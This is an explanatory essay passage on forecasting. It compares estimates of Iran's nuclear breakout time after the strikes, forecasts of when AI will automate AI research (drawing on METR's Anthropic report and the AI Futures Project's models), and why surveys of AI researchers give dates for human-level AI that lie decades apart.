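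| Finished weapon, one track after the other | 4 to 9 months | 9 to 18 months |

If Iran could use its uranium stockpile and work on enrichment and weaponization at the same time, bombing its enrichment plants would not have delayed the first weapon, because weaponization would still have taken longer than enrichment. The strikes would have caused a delay only if they had cut Iran off from its uranium, set back its weaponization work or forced it to do the two jobs one after the other.

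### The estimate of May 2026

After the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, compared with three to six months before the war. Slattery and colleagues reported this on 4 May 2026, and added that a second war had not changed the estimate. The prewar estimate came from two sources and the later one from three. Together they imply that the strikes delayed Iran by three to nine months, much as the DIA's leaked assessment had suggested.

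In the table above, nine months to a year fits best if Iran has trouble getting at its uranium. But Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters that Iran still had all of its nuclear material as far as anyone knew. The agencies may instead have raised their estimate of how long weaponization would take. Israel had killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, and Albright told Reuters that this made it much less certain that a bomb would work as intended. The published accounts do not give a separate estimate for each track.

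Other outlets changed the meaning of the Reuters estimate by changing a preposition. Reuters wrote that the strikes had pushed the timeline back *to* nine months to a year. RBC-Ukraine's *US intelligence community says strikes failed* (2026) said they had pushed it back *by* nine to 12 months, which would make the total 12 to 18 months. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) said the timeline had moved "from about nine months to a year", as if those were the figures before and after. A summary of the story on the website Iran Watch gives nine months before the war and a year after it, which would cut the delay to three months. The full Reuters text is the better guide because it gives separate figures for each date.

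The estimate apparently did not lengthen again after the second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to Reuters, American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets, Iran's leaders and its arms industry. Israel hit several nuclear sites, but analysts suggested that few important ones remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. Much of the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs. If the time Iran needs depends on that uranium, destroying other targets does not change the estimate.

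The agencies could repeat the same estimate in May 2026 because they count from a decision to build a bomb, which in their view Iran had not made. Had Iran started work in late June 2025, the nine months would have run out in March. By contrast, the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb while American commentators kept predicting that it would have one in five years.

Later reports give no new estimate of how long Iran would need. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that US agencies believed Iran could still reach the uranium at Isfahan through a narrow access point, which if true would favour the shorter estimates. The Congressional Research Service wrote in October that the current assessed timeline for weaponization was unclear. By November, Iran was moving more of its nuclear infrastructure underground,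 according to CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say*. Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment* reported that defence officials thought they could still act in several months' time. That is an estimate of how long Israel can wait before it strikes, though readers could easily mistake it for the time Iran needs to build a bomb.

### Political incentives

Netanyahu and the White House gave short estimates while they were making the case for strikes, and declared the programme finished once the strikes were over. The timing is suspicious, and they may have chosen whichever figure supported what they wanted to do, but an honest forecaster could have changed their estimates in the same way. Anyone who thinks uranium is the bottleneck should expect Iran to need little time while it has both uranium and working plants, and much longer after bombs have wrecked the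 plants and buried the uranium.

The next change is harder to defend. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) recounts that Trump justified the second war by claiming that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat, only months after the US government said Iran's key facilities had been "obliterated". American and Iranian officials have both said that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium. Iran might still have used uranium it had already enriched, but in that case the earlier claim about the facilities was wrong or left out the most important condition.

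Intelligence analysts had reason to feel pressure as well. In August 2025 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the DIA, whose agency's assessment had angered Trump (Military Times, *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency*, 2025). Hegseth removed two other senior officers at the same time, so the assessment may not have been the only reason. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test" (*Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the Firing*, 2025).

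Eight months after the firing, the agencies still estimated that Iran would need a year or less, which implied that the president's second war had achieved little against the nuclear programme. If fear had shaped the later estimates, they should have moved towards "years", which suggests that the analysts did not give in to pressure. But the public knows the figure only through anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons for embarrassing the president. Reuters also mentioned "outlier assessments" within the agencies but gave no figures for them.

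An official can also be selective without saying anything false. One source told CNN that Kurilla wanted to prepare for the most challenging contingency, which is part of a commander's job and a reason to quote the early end of a range. CSIS thinks that missing the attack of 7 October 2023 made Israeli intelligence favour early warning. Gabbard testified in March that Iran was not building a weapon. In June, after Trump had said she was wrong, she said Iran could produce one "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Her statements could both be true, because Iran could be able to build a weapon without having decided to, and the pressure on her may have changed only which point she stressed.

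## How soon AI could automate AI research

AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If models could take over the rest of a researcher's job, each generation of AI could speed up work on the next. Forecasters call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and their estimates of when it will happen are changing quickly. In November 2026, one small group moved its estimates earlier by a year or more, less than three months after its previous update. Others who had read the same new evidence thought the group had revised its estimates too much.

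Nobody can check these forecasts against an outcome yet, and researchers have no agreed formula for how much work automating AI research will take, as they do for breaking RSA-2048.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Barnett

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the group that changed its dates. Ege Erdil co-wrote the chess engine study that produced the λ of about 0.4 and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Both spoke to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. Kokotajlo reportedly put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

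Those two chances may be closer than they sound. If each man's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.5, Kokotajlo's median is at most about two years away and Erdil's is just over three. With a log standard deviation of 1, Erdil's median is about five years away and Kokotajlo's is unchanged. Erdil may also think there is some chance that an explosion never happens, in which case his median would be later still or would not exist.

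Erdil and Kokotajlo used to be much further apart. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the transcript of a 2025 debate, Erdil agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as those of Matthew Barnett, another researcher. Barnett's were perhaps three times as long as those of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Erdil recalled a similar spread in a November 2023 dialogue, where the forecaster Ajeya Cotra was about where Barnett was and Kokotajlo about where Amodei was. Two threefold gaps would make Erdil's timelines about nine times as long as Kokotajlo's.

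Erdil and Barnett differed mainly because Erdil expected AI to take much longer to develop agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps without help. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines competing views podcast* gives Erdil a median of 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett 10 to 15, though the person who posted it had not heard the podcast and did not vouch for the summary. Around the same time, Patel interviewed Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

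If agency was the bottleneck, the progress of coding agents since then was a good reason for Erdil to shorten his estimate. But it is hard to tell how much his view changed between estimating three decades and giving a 20% chance within about two years, because the endpoint also changed. According to the summary, the 2025 debate was about when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year. AI could take over research at a few laboratories long before it had that effect on the economy, so someone could consistently expect AI to take over the research in 2028 and growth to pass 5% in 2050.

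### Coders, researchers and experts

The AI Futures Project avoids some of this confusion by defining its milestones in terms of what a company would give up.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
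| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

The first forecast comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the other two come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now expects the second, harder milestone before the date it gave in April for the first.

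Forecasters use many other endpoints. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several, including when humans no longer take part in AI research, when AI first affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. His estimate therefore differs from the group's by months.

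People disagree more sharply about the time between the second and third milestones. Zvi and the AI Futures Project expect superhuman AI researchers to build better AI quickly, so that the third milestone soon follows. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think progress outside AI research depends on work that AI researchers cannot speed up much, such as collecting data in other fields. If that work took five years, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would imply expert-level AI in all fields in 2032. Tadepalli thinks such a bottleneck is plausible but isn't sure of it, and points out that evidence about AI research cannot rule it out.

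### METR's report on Anthropic

Most of the movement in November followed a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* gives the report's title as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as before, as measured by scores on well-specified tests.

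Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's central estimate was about 1.9 times the old pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. Applying the 80% to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6.

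The low end would have surprised few people. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. But the central figure surprised the AI Futures Project. Under its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November had less than a 4% chance.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. Zvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would do most to settle the argument. Cotra, who works at METR, told critics that the debate needed far more, and better, concrete evidence.

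The faster pace may have other causes. Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis did not settle how much AI contributed. METR had judged that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build each model, explained little of it. Tadepalli thinks the compute used for experiments is a more likely cause. If he is right, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than 80%, and computing power matters more to the forecast than the number of AI researchers.

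### Whether compute sets a ceiling

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and they need chips to do it. A company with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips might find that most of them were waiting for their experiments to run. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so output still grows without limit as labour does, but more slowly. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, output has a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2 for ρ = −1, 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2.

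The ceiling matters little at first:

| Research labour (today = 1) | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = −0.4 | Output at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 |

The highest and lowest outputs differ by only about half with ten times the labour, but sixteenfold with unlimited labour. Forecasters who agree about the speedup today can therefore disagree completely about where it will lead, and early data will do little to help them choose between forecasts.

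METR's figures allow a rough test of the lowest ceiling. At ρ = −1, an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times normal would require 5.7 times the labour, and adding more labour could raise the pace by at most another 18%. A pace of 2.6 times normal, the top of the range, would be impossible. At ρ = −0.2, a pace of 1.7 would require about three times the labour, and most of the possible gain would remain. The test is rough because it assumes equal weights for compute and labour and leaves out any penalty for working in parallel.

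Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that ρ is close to zero and the ceiling is high. Economists have mostly estimated ρ for ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment changes slowly, and those estimates may be a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold rise in labour. Researchers with far more time to think could plan each experiment more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. Better algorithms also help, because they let the same chips train more models of a given ability.

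The main objection is that small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Some improvements work on a small model but fail on a big one. Researchers may be able to learn what they need only from models near the size of the largest. If so, and if the largest models keep growing, a fixed stock of chips will allow fewer useful experiments each year, and adding researchers won't help much.

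The econometric paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to estimate the exponent from the records of four leading AI laboratories, and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. The version with a straightforward measure of research compute found that compute and labour are substitutes, which implies no ceiling. When compute was measured relative to the size of the largest models, the model found that they are complements, which implies a ceiling. The data cannot determine which measure is right, because that depends on whether small experiments are good enough, which Davidson and his critics were already disputing.

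The ceiling also depends on K staying at 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so each doubling of compute doubles the ceiling. With ten times as many chips, even the forecaster who chose ρ = −1 would get a ceiling of 20 times today's pace. A low ceiling is therefore a much stronger argument against an explosion within one year, before a company can build many new data centres, than against one within ten years.

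### More AI researchers or better ones

The AI Futures model, the computer simulation behind the group's forecasts, treats coding and judgement separately, and the number of AI workers mainly affects coding. At each level of ability, AI can do a certain share of coding tasks. The model combines the work of AI agents and human engineers into a total amount of coding labour, counting each extra worker for less when many work in parallel, much as N^λ × q does. It then limits how much this labour can achieve, based on the compute available for experiments.

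Quality enters mainly as research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running and draw the right conclusions from them. Better taste raises the value of every experiment without using any more chips, so the ceiling on labour does not apply to it. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project listed its forecasters' median settings for taste:

| | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead | Kokotajlo |
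|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI's taste improves | 2.3 (previously 2.1) | 2.69 | 3 |
| Advantage of top researchers over the median | 4 times (previously 3.7) | 4.35 times | 4 times |

The three nearly agree about how much the best researchers' taste is worth. If the parallel penalty were the only limit on coders, matching a fourfold advantage in taste would take about seven times as many coders at λ = 0.7 and 32 times as many at λ = 0.4. If compute capped the gain from adding coders at twofold, no number of them would match it. A model that counted only workers would therefore predict much slower progress than this one, particularly if compute were scarce.

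Lifland and Kokotajlo differ more about how fast AI's research taste improves. At a constant rate, an improvement that took 24 months on Lifland's setting would take about 18 on Kokotajlo's. Lifland raised his setting partly because of early results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste. Halstead reported that Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in these results on tasks with verifiable answers. Such tasks may not be typical, because much of a research director's judgement goes into choosing questions whose answers nobody will know for a year, and a test of that judgement would take a year to mark.

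A revision to the forecasting model also added delays it had left out. Until August, it assumed that a better algorithm took effect at once, but a company has to train a new AI model to benefit from it. Adding that step made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would stretch the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least six months. Trammell's objection about the robot factory was similar, and 25% seems a low weight for it.

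### Task length, coding uplift and revenue

To turn this into dates, the model needs a measure of how far AI is from Automated Coder. By August it had three measures: task length, coding uplift and revenue.

Task length is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. METR measures it on a set of software tasks and has found that it doubles every few months. In April Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every four months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. He also cut the task length required for Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. His median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and perhaps a third of that shift came from lowering the required task length.

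The group acknowledged in August that it was unclear what task length corresponded to the Automated Coder milestone, or whether any finite length did. It therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

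The result is not very sensitive to the finish line. The full model uses an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds under four months. The starting point matters much more:

| Uplift today | Months to 20x, doubling every 3.5 months | Months to 20x, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 |

The first two rows come from a METR study that measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The last row is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, who Kokotajlo suspected were overestimating their own speedup. The faster doubling time comes from the same surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means doubling every two months, but the estimate was lengthened to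 3.5 because Anthropic's latest model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Two people who accept every step of the method can therefore get nine months or 44 months, depending on the uplift and doubling time they choose.

The third measure is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a forecaster guesses how much such a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. If the guess were 30 times today's revenue, reaching it would take 25 months if revenue grew fivefold each year, or 21 months if it grew sevenfold. Both rates assume that growth will slow, because Anthropic's revenue had been rising tenfold each year.

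Kokotajlo became more confident when all three measures gave him roughly the same date. But the measures were not independent. One person had guessed all the inputs, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unintentionally favoured their existing views. All three measures also extrapolate the recent success of a few companies, so a slowdown in AI progress would make all three inaccurate.

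In November the group applied several new methods to METR's findings, this time to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, using only runs with an AI-driven pace of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Steady growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
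| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

These dates are between three and about 19 months after November 2026. One team looking at one report can therefore get a sixfold range just by changing how it extrapolates.

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The team kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's figure, and even in Kokotajlo's version these were less than 4% of runs. Conditioning on new evidence is sound if the model is right. But when something happens that was very unlikely under the model, the model may well be wrong, and the runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The team looked for errors in its model but reached no strong conclusions. It also tried requiring an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May, which made the forecasts later because it implied slower growth since then.

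Lifland's record shows how hard it is to know which way to correct a model. The original *AI 2027* was a scenario published in 2025, which AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes as a story backed by numerical forecasts. Lifland's model for it gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted the model and chose a median of 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better estimate. By November he had moved his median for a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

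### Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these rest on tests that make AI look far more capable than it is on real work. Test designers need tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, so they end up with tidier tasks than those researchers face. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's success rates on real tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google followed with a similar chart.

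By Naam's reading, AI at Google reached an 80% success rate only on tasks about nine minutes long. His figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after he raised it to account for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

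Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap between METR's tests and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a factor of two or three and is not growing fast. Naam's gaps may be larger partly because METR times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist in the relevant code might need only a tenth as long. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would cut his gaps to about three and four. Naam mentions this, but treats it as explaining only part of the gap. The estimates may also differ because Naam uses an 80% success rate and Redwood appears to use 50%.

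A 33-fold error amounts to five doublings of task length. That would delay the date by 20 months if task length doubles every four months, or by five years if it doubles every year. A 2.5-fold error would add only five months at the faster rate. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon overcomes even a large gap, so his more important claim is that growth is slower than the forecasts assume. He finds that task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, but if the slower growth continues, every forecast based on task length is too early.

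The criticism is less of a problem for forecasts based on uplift. An engineer who hands dozens of short tasks a day to AI may work much faster even if it fails at tasks longer than 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project had already given task length less weight in August. Naam's figures do make it harder to believe the Anthropic employees who said AI had made them four times as productive, because most of that gain would have to come from short tasks or from a much better model.

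Both sides may also be right about different companies. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam relies on figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable ones. He calls the redactions irresponsible for a company making such claims about its own pace. If Anthropic published success rates by task length, it could settle some of this disagreement within a week.

### Slowdowns and pauses

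In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's authors admitted that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for events such as governments stepping in to slow AI down. Their published notes implied that the forecasts did, but some authors had assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

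Because of the ambiguity, two authors with identical views about the technology could have given medians a year apart if only one of them included the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Take the 21-month estimate from the uplift method, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. A 40% chance of a slowdown that adds two years raises the unconditional median to about 33 months.

Differing assumptions about a slowdown probably account for little of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If both gave a 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 without a slowdown, Erdil would have to think it 60% likely that someone would delay it past that date to reach an overall estimate of 20%. Some people may believe that, but Erdil's arguments in 2025 were about agency.

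Even forecasters who state a condition about the pace of AI development word it differently. In November the AI Futures team assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is looser than assuming the fastest feasible pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Dwarkesh Patel added the condition "absent any slowing down" when he summarized that view, as quoted by Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

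In 2026, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Strictly speaking, development was then slower than was technically feasible, so a forecast conditional on the fastest feasible pace no longer applied. But few people would call a few weeks a substantial slowdown, so a forecast using the November wording would still have applied.

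A single three-week pause adds about 3% to a 21-month forecast, far less than the uncertainty about uplift. If a company stopped all its research for three weeks every quarter, the 21 months would become about 27. Pausing a training run delays research by less than the length of the pause if staff can continue other experiments, and it may even help them by freeing chips. The pause causes a full delay only when the paused run is the bottleneck.

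80,000 Hours doubts that companies will pause for long on their own, because rivals can use each week of a pause to win customers, investors and staff. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their main argument for this is their forecast. If governments act on it, the accuracy of the forecast for 2027 will be as hard to judge as that of the estimates for Iran was after the bombing.

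## Why surveys on human-level AI give dates decades apart

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. It randomly assigned some of them a question about tasks and the others a question about occupations. Those asked about tasks saw an even chance of this by 2047, and those asked about occupations by 2116.

In the Soviet, vaccine and Iranian cases, the people who gave different dates also had different jobs, information and motives, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference came from the exact question each was answering. But when survey respondents are split at random into groups of hundreds, the groups should have about the same backgrounds and opinions on average, so a gap of 69 years almost certainly comes from the questions.

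### Tasks and occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version, published under the same title, that most groups responded at similar rates.

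For the tasks question, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the occupations question, 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, yet respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why but suggest several possible reasons.

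One difference is that only the tasks question had a condition. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the 2047 estimate is conditional, unlike the 2116 one. If researchers expected a war or some other catastrophe to interrupt their work, that would make the 2116 estimate later.

Other points on the two curves show that this can't be the main reason. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, calculates that the occupations group gave a 20% chance by 2051. The tasks group gave slightly more than 50% by the same year, assuming no disruption. If that condition were the only difference, the chance of no disruption multiplied by 50% could be no more than 20%. Researchers would then have to think a serious disruption to science by 2051 was at least 60% likely, and few of them can have believed that.

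Before giving a date, the occupations group also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be replaced. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Picturing a hard case in detail may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

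AI Impacts has found the same pattern in every survey since 2016. It sent out the latest one, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
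| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date of 2042 was already old when it appeared. Researchers had given an estimate of 18 years before seeing any of the AI models of 2025 and 2026, but someone who read the date in autumn 2026 might think they expected to wait 16. The response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found people to survey.

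### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer in its 2023 survey. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations). For the tasks question, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

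Adamczewski gives the median answers before anyone fitted curves to them:

| Milestone | When asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

The same group of researchers put an even chance at 2043, 2063, 2093 or some time well after 2073, depending on which of four forms they received. Grace and colleagues do not know whether asking for years or for probabilities gives more accurate answers. People who see a list ending at 40 years may take it as a hint that 40 years is a reasonable estimate, though the survey did not test this.

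People who received the same form also disagreed widely. When asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers between seven and 50 years away. For machines doing every occupation, the range was 20 to 200 years. Yet when AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task, only 10% said "a lot".

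Respondents' backgrounds explained only a little of the spread in dates. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the others on the tasks question. Years in the field and citation counts made no significant difference.

Adamczewski thinks the two questions describe the same event, so he combines the answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that writers will otherwise choose whichever of the two dates suits them. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier date, one gave both, and 13 gave neither.

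His combined forecast would stop writers from choosing between forecasts, but it would also hide how much the answer depends on the question, which is one of the survey's most consistent findings. His advice against quoting the median alone is sounder. Readers who learn that researchers see a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 can at least tell that the researchers are very unsure.

### What "2050" leaves out

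The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel that answers new questions every month. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI.

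The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour and still qualify. The institute then asked for the chance that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did.

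The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050. A headline that experts expect AGI "by 2050" leaves out the remaining 20%. If one person held both median views, her overall chances would be lower than the conditional ones:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

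She would think it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by 2050. Her overall chance would reach 50% around 2058, about eight years after the headline date. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

The endpoint is also the panel's agreement that AGI exists, which may come later than AGI itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, describe an error in how the institute reported an earlier result from this kind of question. It had confused a forecast of what panelists would conclude with the chance that they would be right, and it revised its report after critics pointed this out.

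Even the definition is not entirely settled. A footnote in the institute's 2026 post describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile. A journalist could quote either definition.

### Metaculus and Google DeepMind

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The weaker kind has to pass a set of tests that includes a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The stronger kind has to pass a longer and more hostile version of the Turing test and assemble a model car. Metaculus' list of AGI questions from July 2026 gives a median date of August 2028 for the weaker kind and October 2032 for the stronger kind.

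Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people can do, from "full AGI", which would match even exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI*" reports that he gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

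His co-founder Demis Hassabis gives one date for one kind of AGI, but that date has moved quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in October. It also reports that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

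Hassabis may also have changed what he counts as AGI. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him at Davos that January, when he still expected AGI to take five to ten years. He said it would need every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of Einstein or Picasso, as well as the physical skill of an athlete. Reports of the October interview mention only cognitive abilities. If he has dropped the physical requirement, some of the change in his date comes from an easier target, but the reports may have left that requirement out.

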